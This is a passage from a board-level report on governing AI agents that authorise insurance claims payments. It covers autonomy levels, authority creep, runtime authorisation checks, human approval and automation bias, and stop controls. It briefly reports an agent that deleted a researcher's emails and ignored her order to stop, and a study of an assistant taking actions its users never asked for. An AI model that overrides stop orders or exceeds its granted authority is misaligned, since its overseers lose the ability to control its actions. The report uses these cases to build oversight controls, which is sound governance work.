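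The grant of authority should state separately whether an agent may delegate, because agents can call on other agents. Under an old legal maxim, a delegate may not delegate further without permission, and Bucci and Lu want delegated authority to stay within the scope of the original grant as it passes from system to system. Suppose the claims agent hands water damage to one specialist agent and lost luggage to another. If each of the three has its own £3 million total, they can pay out £9 million between them, so they should share one total. The payment records should also let an auditor trace any payment back through the agents to the head of claims and the board. Otherwise the insurer may be unable to show that anyone authorised the payment.

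Withdrawing authority can fail in a similar way. If the head of claims withdraws the claims agent's authority but the specialist agents still have valid passwords, those agents can keep making payments. Bucci and Lu add that a company may withdraw authority while a payment is under way, and that it should decide beforehand whether to let such payments complete.

### From recommending to choosing its own tasks

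An entry also has to settle how far the agent may go without a person, and a company can extend this in steps. For the claims agent they would be:

1. Recommending: the agent reads the claim and suggests an amount, and a handler decides and pays.
2. Preparing: the agent also fills in the payment and drafts the letter, and a handler checks and sends them.
3. Acting with approval: the agent instructs the bank itself once a handler has confirmed the payment.
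4. Acting within limits: the agent pays claims up to £1,000 without asking and passes the others to a handler.
5. Choosing its own tasks: the agent decides what needs doing. It might find that many claims involve one make of boiler, write to every customer who owns one and reopen old claims that now look too low.

Trumpler and colleagues treat the ranking of information as a form of authority. Bucci and Lu hold that a system exercises authority only when it commits resources or changes something, so an agent that only recommends or prepares has none. The first view is probably closer to how offices work. If claims handlers accept nearly every recommendation an agent makes, the agent in effect decides the claims, and the schedule of delegated authority should list it.

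The largest change for the company comes when an agent moves from acting with approval to acting within limits. KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a move from a "human in the loop", who approves each decision, to a "human on the loop", who supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. KPMG, which sells services in this area, expects boards to make sure that management makes the move deliberately and can show that the supervision works in practice. Neither arrangement guarantees that people will review the agent's decisions carefully.

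Published scales divide autonomy differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and to the levels that the car industry uses for driving automation. For its own classification of agents by risk it adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which depend on the role left to the user:

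| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can switch the agent off |

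Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as its designer's choice. Other scales tie autonomy to ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, describes one by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels become possible as AI grows more capable. The first approach is more useful to a board because the company can reverse a design choice. *Defining AI Agents* also cites a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That depends heavily on the definition, because an insurer could produce a level 5 agent in an afternoon by removing the approval step and leaving only an off switch.

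The scale leaves out most of what an insurer's schedule has to contain. Feng and colleagues deliberately hold the agent's tools and surroundings fixed, and they treat the range of things it can do separately, as "agency". An unsupervised agent that only does arithmetic can therefore have the same level as one that moves money. The level doesn't specify the limit per payment, the total per day or whether the company can undo a mistake. Every level also starts from a user's request, so the scale doesn't cover an agent that chooses its own tasks.

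The claims agent is hard to place even where the scale applies. When a handler confirms every payment, it resembles level 4 because it plans the work itself, but also level 1 because it does nothing without permission. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for a claim could be the customer. An agent that often asked customers for photographs might then seem less autonomous, even if nobody at the insurer had looked at a claim.

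Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings, and would lapse if any of them changed. This is also a good rule for an insurer's own schedule. To find the level, the examiner would first run the agent with no help, then add human involvement until it reached a chosen pass rate. The test does not take into account the cost of the remaining failures, and at a pass rate of 95% the claims agent would still get 500 claims a day wrong.

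### Written and effective authority

An agent's effective authority, meaning what it can do with its credentials and tools, may be much larger than the written authority the schedule gives it. Suppose the claims agent signs in to the payment system with an account that the finance department created for its own staff. The account allows payments of up to £50,000 and changes to customers' bank details. The agent's written limit is £1,000, but nothing outside the agent stops it from paying £50,000 to the wrong person.

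The gap between what an AI agent is authorised to do and what it can do often starts with its credentials. Bucci and Lu note that a password or access token can authorise a type of action without its conditions and purposes. An agent that may pay valid claims up to £1,000, for example, could hold a credential that lets it make any payment. They write that if nobody adds the missing controls, the system acts to the limit of its capability, which in effect becomes its authority.

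Joshi and colleagues argue that a separate program, outside the model, should refuse any action that exceeds the agent's limit. They consider it insufficient to put the limit in the agent's instructions, because a language model interprets its instructions and may follow them only partly. For the insurer, the payment system itself should reject a £1,001 payment from the claims agent. A director can ask whether anyone has tested this. In a morning, an engineer working on a test copy can attempt a payment above the limit and a change of bank details, and the results are better evidence than the policy document. The engineer should also test combinations of actions, because an agent that can change a customer's bank details and then pay £900 can send the money to any account without exceeding its payment limit.

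Some agents have authority in practice that nobody has granted in writing. An employee who connects an agent to a work mailbox gives it access to everything the mailbox can reach, even though no schedule of delegated authority lists the agent. Bernhardt (2026), in *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents*, calls such unsanctioned agents a critical blind spot for boards and says that many organisations have no framework for classifying the autonomy already present in their systems. Bernhardt advises companies on AI strategy and presents these claims as his judgement, without figures, in the part of the article open to non-members. A search for active passwords and access tokens would find more of these agents than a questionnaire to department heads, who cannot report agents they don't know about.

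### Authority creep

An AI agent's authority can creep outward after it enters service, as that of Boeing's MCAS did during development. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that introduce agents as decision support, then gradually relax the confirmation requirements and raise the thresholds. The firms end up governing a high-risk system as if it were still a cautious pilot. They quote an account by Saxena, published by the Responsible AI Institute: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The paper gives no figures, so how often this happens is unclear.

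The claims agent might have reached its present powers like this:

| Month | Change | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent pays luggage claims up to £250 after a handler confirms | The board |
| March | Handlers confirm only one payment in ten | A team manager |
| May | Limit rises to £500 to clear a backlog | The head of claims |
| July | Agent takes on water damage | The product team |
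| September | Limit rises to £1,000 and confirmation ends | The head of claims |
| October | Agent gains access to bank details, to resend failed payments | The technology department |

Every change has a reason and was approved by somebody, but the board approved only the January version. By October the agent can pay four times as much per claim, on a new kind of claim, without anyone confirming. Management should compare the live system with the version the board approved, because a monthly review that compared each version with the previous one would find only one small change at a time.

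The insurer could catch most of the drift by tracking the largest payment the agent can make, the kinds of claim it handles, the credentials it holds and the share of its payments that a person confirmed. It could also track how many payments fall just under the limit. An increase may mean that claimants have learned the limit, or that staff will soon ask to raise it.

Measuring creep will not stop it if managers can approve each change themselves. The insurer could require new board approval once the changes since the board's last approval together double what the agent can pay in a day or end human confirmation. An expiry date has a similar effect, because the agent loses its powers unless somebody approves the whole entry again. Approvers may renew it without much scrutiny, but they will at least have seen the October version.

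According to Joshi and colleagues, the model risk guidance that three American banking regulators issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves each bank responsible for governing them. A bank could therefore satisfy the guidance and still have no process for overseeing an agent whose authority is growing.

### Why the agent's acts bind the company

Suppose a human claims handler at an insurer has a £1,000 limit but offers a customer £1,400, and the customer accepts. In English and American law the insurer usually has to pay the £1,400, though it can discipline the handler. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company cannot rely on a private limit that an outsider knew nothing about if its own conduct led the outsider reasonably to believe that somebody could act for it.

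Software does not fit this doctrine neatly, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes them loyalty and can be sued for exceeding the agreed powers. A program cannot agree to anything and has no money to pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law published in 2006, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. An English High Court judge took a similar view in 2007.

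A company is usually bound by what its program does, because the law treats the program's act as the company's own. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an American insurer's computer reinstated a driver's lapsed policy after he had killed a pedestrian. The insurer blamed the computer, but the federal appeals court held the insurer to the policy. Nearly all American states have since adopted a uniform law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

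Lawyers disagree about whether the instrument theory still applies when software chooses its own steps. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, had reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The majority held that they were binding. It judged what B2C2 had known by the state of mind of the programmer who wrote its trading software, because the programs did exactly what he had designed them to do. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, since no programmer chose the £1,400 or could have predicted it.

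Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts should apply agency law to AI systems. Judges would then ask what authority the company gave the system and what authority an outsider could reasonably assume it had. They could work through these questions even when nobody can explain the software's choice. The objection is that agency law divides losses partly by holding human agents liable when they exceed their authority. Software can't be held liable, so the loss stays with the company or the customer.

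The two theories give the same answer in ordinary cases, and the customer who reasonably accepted £1,400 gets the money. They may differ over strange offers, though neither is likely to help a customer who accepts £20,000 for a cracked phone screen and must have known it was an error. An insurer can often reclaim money paid by mistake, but pursuing thousands of customers for £200 each would rarely be worth the cost. The insurer could reduce the problem by telling customers, rather than only stating in the delegation schedule, that any offer above £1,000 needs written confirmation from a person. Customers would then find it harder to claim that they relied on the agent.

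### Checking authority while the agent runs

Internal limits seldom protect a company against outsiders, so they have to work before the agent acts. Security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on this in 2026. The trade-press report *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance* lists dangers including accountability gaps and privilege escalation, in which a system gains more access than its owner intended. According to Joshi and colleagues, the agencies recommend checking an agent's authority at every action instead of once when it starts.

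AgenticRei, a prototype built by Joshi and colleagues, intercepts each action an AI agent attempts and identifies the actor, the action and its target. A separate program compares these with the company's rules and permits or blocks the action. If no rule applies, or the program fails, AgenticRei blocks the action. The language model has no part in the decision, so an attacker who tricks the model can make it attempt a forbidden payment but cannot get the payment past the check.

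In the payments example from Joshi and colleagues, the agent may not make a high-value payment without presenting treasury approval. The threshold is one of the rules, and the system records which version of the rules applied to each decision. Raising the threshold therefore leaves a record, and the company can require authorisation for the change. Joshi and colleagues have not yet solved the related problem of letting a junior authority add rules without overriding those of a senior one. The insurer would need a solution if the head of claims were to adjust the agent within limits set by the board.

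Each check took under ten milliseconds in preliminary measurements on a single machine. However, the prototype only simulates verifying approvals, and its designers have not yet connected it to the systems companies use to run agents. They also acknowledge that writing the rules takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, which few claims departments have.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) addresses a different weakness. An agent can issue a refund within its limit and still act against its owner's wishes, for example because the refund needed a manager's attention or the company had suspended refunds. The paper's design, AgentBound, consults three sets of rules, covering what the agent may access, what its owner wants, and the action's effects as declared by the receiving system. The strictest result applies, and a manager's approval cannot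 authorise an action that the access rules forbid.

AgentBound also covers agents that run for months. The owner signs a long-term delegation with a maximum scope and an expiry date, but the agent cannot act on it directly. For each cycle of work, the system issues a short-lived permission under the latest rules. If the insurer's board tightened the rules, the agent would follow the new ones from its next cycle. Each action produces a signed receipt, so an auditor can later rerun the decision against the rules in force at the time. Kaul and colleagues, two of whom work at eBay, have published a plan for testing the system but no results.

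Both designs depend on every action going through the check, so the finance department's old account would have to be closed. They also depend on the quality of the rules. If the claims agent misreads the policy on water damage and pays £200 to someone who is owed nothing, a checking program would let the payment through, because the agent is authorised to make small payments on that kind of claim. The program would stop that payment, and the other 499 that day, only if the insurer had also written the water damage rule into the check correctly.

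## Human approval and the ability to stop an agent

Companies usually rely on a person to catch the wrong payments that a checking program lets through. That person may approve each action, watch the agent work or review what it did. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | For the claims agent |
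|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or refuses each action before it takes effect | The action does not happen | A handler confirms every payment |
| Watching | Follows the agent as it runs and can block an action or halt the agent | The action goes ahead | A supervisor sees payments on a live screen and can stop them |
| Review afterwards | Checks some or all actions that have already taken effect | The action stands | An auditor rechecks a sample of yesterday's claims |

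The first two correspond to KPMG's "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Approval keeps money from leaving the company when the handler is absent, which makes it look the safest, but handlers who confirm everything without reading it are more common than absent ones.

Monitoring suits agents whose mistakes build up gradually. The claims agent decides a claim about every nine seconds, day and night, so a supervisor cannot judge each payment but might notice refusals rising over a morning. The supervisor also has to stay attentive. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over from the software, was watching a television show on her phone. Anthropic's research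 on its coding agent, Claude Code, is more encouraging. Experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

Reviewing decisions afterwards is too late to prevent the first mistake, but the reviewer can take as long as the case needs. Some companies review only disputed decisions. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025), EU law lets online platforms moderate content automatically but requires them to involve qualified staff when a user challenges a decision. At the insurer, reviewing only complaints would miss most overpayments, because few customers complain about being paid too much.

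### Four conditions for approval to work

Managers often tell boards that a human approves the agent's actions, so the company has the risk under control. That conclusion follows only if four things are true of the person approving:

1. The person has time to check each action.
2. The person has the information needed to judge it.
3. The person is able to refuse.
4. The person does refuse when the agent is wrong.

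A director can calculate how much time reviewers have for each claim. Before the agent, 250 handlers each settled 40 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or about 11 minutes a claim. If 45 handlers confirm all 10,000 of the agent's payments, they have two minutes for each claim, and if ten do it, they have 27 seconds. Much of the saving from the agent comes from cutting this time, so managers will be under pressure to cut it further. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving people no other duties while they oversee a system.

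The second condition fails when the approval screen shows an action without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle computer files, analysed 290 reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. A screen that asks a claims handler to confirm "£200, water damage" has the same fault, because the handler needs the policy clause and the customer's photographs to know whether the £200 is due. Adding an explanation does not always help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from software. They chose less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, readable explanation.

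People may also have the formal power to refuse but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were responsible for checking the automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The insurer would create the same problem if it paid handlers a bonus based on the number of claims they confirmed.

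An approval step that changes nothing may not help the company legally. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority AEPD, quotes guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, which state that a company cannot avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply the computer's result without any real influence on it, the law still treats the decision as automated.

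### Do people refuse when the system is wrong?

A handler with enough time, information and authority may still approve a bad payment because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. Aviation researchers first described this bias, and much of the best recent evidence comes from medicine.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that appeared to come from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

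| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the misleading cases right. The AI was simulated, and its 30% error rate was far higher than a hospital should tolerate, so the figures do not predict how often radiologists make mistakes at work.

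Training did not remove the effect in a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small, but the result is more worrying because the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

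Yan (2026) tested human approval of an AI agent's actions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The study had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action approved these seven 40% of the time, spending about eight seconds on each decision. A second group approved them 46% of the time, even though a model had already approved most of the routine actions, leaving people fewer to review. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control.

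Some of Yan's participants may have liked the assistant's ideas. Of those who had to approve each action, 88% let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Liking the idea is a weaker excuse for an insurer's handler who approves a payment that the policy does not cover.

Anthropic tested approvals in Claude Code, where users had to confirm commands before the agent ran them. According to a blog summary by the software vendor Hyrax, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check it had built. The decline over a session is still consistent with what Anthropic's *How we built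 Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Not every study finds strong automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing tasks unlike their jobs. Where experts did realistic work, the effect was much weaker or absent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

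Claims handlers know their work, so they would probably do better than Yan's volunteers. But they also confirm far more decisions in a day than any of these experiments required, which would make them do worse. A board can therefore learn from published studies that human approval may fail, but not how often its own handlers miss an error.

### What an approval rate means

Managers are likely to offer the board an approval rate instead. Suppose the insurer's handlers confirm every payment and approve 99% of them. The agent may be very good, or the handlers may not be checking the payments. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this could reflect trust in the tool or a lack of independent judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude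 Code* reports a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, though Anthropic acknowledges that most of those requests probably concerned safe, routine commands.

A long run of approvals does not show that people have come to trust an agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company should not end human confirmation because of such a run, although doing so was one of the steps that gradually expanded the claims agent's authority.

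Two very different insurers could report the same 99%:

| Each day | Good agent, attentive handlers | Weak agent, inattentive handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent proposes | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong payments among them | 105 | 500 |
| Payments the handlers refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Wrong payments that go out | 5 | 400 |

The board sees only the refusals and the approval rate, but the other two figures are the ones that matter. A low approval rate would be as ambiguous as a high one, because handlers may refuse many payments when the agent is bad or when they distrust a good one.

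### Planting known errors

A company can tell these explanations apart by planting errors and checking whether its reviewers catch them. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which at unpredictable moments adds fictional weapons and other threats to the X-ray images security staff are screening, then immediately tells staff whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends this as a model for overseeing automated decisions.

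Clinical laboratories have a similar practice called proficiency testing. An outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents it already knows, the staff analyse them as they would a patient's, and the organisation checks the results. US laboratories must take part for many kinds of test. Staff can often recognise the test samples and may take extra care with them, so planted claims have to look ordinary.

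Suppose that over a month the insurer mixes 200 fictional claims with known errors into the handlers' queue. The payment system blocks these claims from reaching the bank even if a handler approves them. At the first insurer in the table, handlers refuse 190 of the 200, a catch rate of 95%. At the second, they refuse 40, or 20%. Dividing the 100 real refusals a day by the catch rate estimates how many wrong payments the agent proposed:

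- First insurer: 100 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 105 wrong payments a day, of which about 5 got through.
- Second insurer: 100 ÷ 0.20 = 500 wrong payments a day, of which about 400 got through.

The estimate is rough. If handlers catch 40 of 200 planted claims, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 26%, so roughly 290 to 590 wrong payments would get through each day. With only ten planted claims, the estimate would be almost useless. The calculation also assumes that handlers refuse only wrong payments, so someone has to recheck a sample of refusals to check this.

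The planted errors also need to be as hard to spot as real ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. If the insurer planted only absurd claims, such as £900 for a lost umbrella, its handlers would look more vigilant than they are. A better test would copy a plausible mistake, such as the misread rule on water damage. The experts in *EduPanel* also often recognised a problem without changing their own ratings, so the insurer should count only the payments that handlers refused, not the doubts they mention later.

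Handlers may see planted claims as a trap. The EDPS checklist advises organisations to plant anomalies only where this harms neither the operators' performance nor the public, and to investigate the causes of failures instead of looking for someone to blame. A low catch rate usually points to a problem with the workload or the screen, and if managers punish individuals for it, handlers will soon refuse sound claims to be safe.

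The tests also show whether a change to the process works. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors, half the AI advice contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the chatbot's average accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, generated by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The insurer could try a similar signal on its approval screen and plant the same kinds of error before and after adding it.

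### A stop control that works

People who watch an agent need a way to stop it, and so do managers who find a fault in last week's claims. A stop control is credible if it meets four tests.

The means of stopping an agent must be outside the agent's control. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction to stop went to the same model that was deleting the messages. To stop its agent, the insurer should disable the agent's account in the payment system, along with the accounts of any specialist agents it calls on. None of those agents should hold a credential that could restore an account.

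A named person must be able to stop the agent without asking permission. The EDPS checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says operators should be able to halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. At the insurer, the head of claims and the duty manager hold this power. An unnecessary one-hour stop would delay about 400 claims, and few customers would notice. If the water damage fault is real, the agent makes about 20 wrong decisions an hour, so waiting 16 hours for a director's approval would add more than 300. A duty manager who expects a reprimand for a false alarm will probably wait, so the board should agree beforehand that nobody will be reprimanded for stopping the agent in good faith.

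Staff must have rehearsed stopping the agent. For example, the duty manager could switch it off for an hour without warning the claims team, and record how long payments took to stop, which agents kept running, and what happened to payments already on their way to the bank. A rehearsal on a test copy is safer but will not uncover a forgotten account in the live system. A director would learn more from the date and result of the last rehearsal than from an assurance that the agent has an off switch.

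The work must also be able to continue without the agent, because a manager will hesitate to stop it knowing that urgent claims will go unpaid. The people who take over need recent practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her observation to today's agents and argues that they are eroding their overseers' skills. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the remedy takes little effort. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing operators' decisions without the system.

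### When human review adds error

If people catch so few mistakes, a company might do better with less human review. Anthropic argued this when it made an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. According to Hyrax, the check blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for human testers, and its performance did not decline as a session went on. Earlier research on predicting reoffending points the same way. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who made the final prediction with an algorithm's advice did better than people without it, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Review also takes customers' time, and a company that believes its approval step works may neglect better controls.

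*Man and machine* also cites contrary research, in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases that defendants had not contested were 6% more accurate with an AI assistant and took over 25% less time on each requirement. Human review can be worth keeping when the software helps the reviewer find the relevant evidence.

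A more basic objection to relying on machines is that an automated check cannot detect some errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), which is about the review of scientific papers, argues that AI errors are correlated, while human errors are spread across many people. An automated check could therefore misread the water damage rule in the same way as the claims agent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a comparable problem in America's food assistance programme. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, compared with 27 when staff also reviewed cases the AI had not flagged.

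The insurer therefore has good reason to stop asking handlers to confirm every small payment, provided that it uses some of the time saved for better review. Checking 10,000 claims a day for two minutes each takes 45 people, while checking a random sample of 200 for ten minutes each takes five. If a fault affects one claim in twenty, the sample will contain about ten bad claims on an average day, and reviewers with enough time should recognise several of them. If a fault affects one claim in a hundred, the sample will contain no bad claims on about one day in seven.

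Sampling does not protect customers outside the sample, and the EDPS notes that it may hide errors that affect only particular groups. Handlers should therefore keep making the decisions that the fuller schedule entry leaves to them, such as refusals, because mistakes there do the most harm and are hardest to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms are moving in this direction, with people reviewing plans before the agent acts and the agent flagging irreversible steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people examine a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones.

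## Operational resilience: critical services that depend on agents

An insurer that switches off its claims agent must still pay claims, so its board needs to know how long the company could manage without the agent. Regulators treat this as part of operational resilience, which is a company's ability to prevent, cope with, recover from and learn from disruptions. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and insurers, assumes that every company will sometimes be unable to provide its services. It expects boards to decide in advance how much disruption is tolerable. Its rules bind only financial companies, but a hospital or an airline could use the same method.

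### The regulators' method

The method has four steps:

1. The company names its important services.
2. It sets an impact tolerance for each one, which is the most disruption it will accept.
3. It maps the people, technology, information and suppliers that each service needs.
4. It tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

An important service has users outside the company, and losing it could endanger the company's finances, its policyholders or the wider financial system. The PRA wants a relatively short list of these services, so that directors can use it to decide where to spend money. The insurer would list paying claims but not the claims agent, which is one of the things that service needs. Australian insurers have less choice. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and under its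 *CPS 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), claims processing is a critical operation at every insurer that cannot justify an exception.

An impact tolerance always includes a length of time, and a company can also include a number or value of transactions. The PRA sets the limit where further disruption would threaten the company's soundness or its policyholders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial companies treat their customers, sets it at the first point where disruption causes consumers intolerable harm, according to its *Building operational resilience* (2021). The FCA means harm that consumers cannot easily recover from, according to Browne Jacobson's *Three peaks of consumer protection* (2023).

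One service can therefore have two tolerances. A family without hot water would suffer long before unpaid £200 claims threatened the insurer's solvency, so the insurer would reach its FCA tolerance first. Suppose the board sets that tolerance at four days of disruption or 34,000 unpaid small claims, whichever comes first.

Mapping shows what could cause such a backlog. The PRA gives the example of a bank whose risk department must clear each trade. Clearance is then part of the trading service, and the bank must be able to keep clearance going. By the same reasoning, an insurer's map should include an agent that only sorts claims into routine and suspicious if the insurer pays no claim until the agent has sorted it. The map should also include agents that play no part in settling claims but can change the systems involved, such as a coding agent in the technology department.

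| What the claims service needs | If it stops | If it runs but is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model rented from a supplier | The claims agent stops | The agent repeats one mistake on every claim a rule covers |
| Policy database | Nobody can check what a customer is covered for | The agent pays on lapsed policies |
| Payment system | Neither the agent nor the staff can pay | Some customers receive the money twice |
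| Claims handlers | Refusals and hardship cases wait | Handlers confirm payments that are not due |
| Coding agent with access to the claims system | Repairs take longer | One bad change takes the system down |

The usual exercise mainly covers what happens when a resource is unavailable. The last column is an addition to it, and is the more important column for AI agents.

The PRA wants companies' tests to concentrate on recovery, since a tolerance assumes that the disruption has already happened. It also wants them to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed the tolerance. The board must judge whether those failures are acceptable and explain its reasons to supervisors. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial companies to test their continuity plans at least yearly, and again after any substantive change to the systems behind a critical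 function. A supplier's update to the claims agent's model should probably count as such a change, in which case an EU insurer would have to test again after each update.

The duties of boards are similar in the three places, though the EU's rules deal only with technology.

| | UK | Australia | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | PRA's SS1/21 and FCA's SYSC 15A | CPS 230 | DORA |
| What the board approves | Important services, impact tolerances and a written self-assessment | Tolerance levels and the continuity plan | Resilience strategy, including the tolerance for technology risk |
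| What the board receives | Assessments of services and tolerances, and scenario analyses | Test results and regular updates on operational risk | A report from senior technology staff at least once a year |
| When disruption exceeds the limit | The company tells the FCA | Management gives the board a repair plan and tells APRA within 24 hours | The company reports major incidents to the authorities |

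The British and Australian rules allow some delegation. APRA's *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026) lets boards delegate more detailed tolerance levels to senior managers, provided these align with what the board approved. The PRA does not expect each director to be a technical expert, but it expects the board as a whole to know enough to challenge management. DORA is stricter about final responsibility. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* notes that the management body bears "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk and so must be routinely involved in managing it.

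### Tolerance, appetite and recovery time

Board papers on resilience use three measures that are easy to confuse.

| Measure | What it limits | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | How much risk the company accepts in advance, including how often things go wrong | No more than 1% of small claims settled wrongly over a year |
| Impact tolerance | How bad a single disruption may become | Four days, or 34,000 unpaid claims |
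| Recovery time objective | How long one system may take to come back | The claims agent is working again within two days |

The PRA tells companies to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set an impact tolerance, although both matter to risk appetite. Otherwise, a director who hears that the model supplier has had only one outage in three years might accept a generous limit, even though customers would wait just as long for their money in a rare outage as in a common one.

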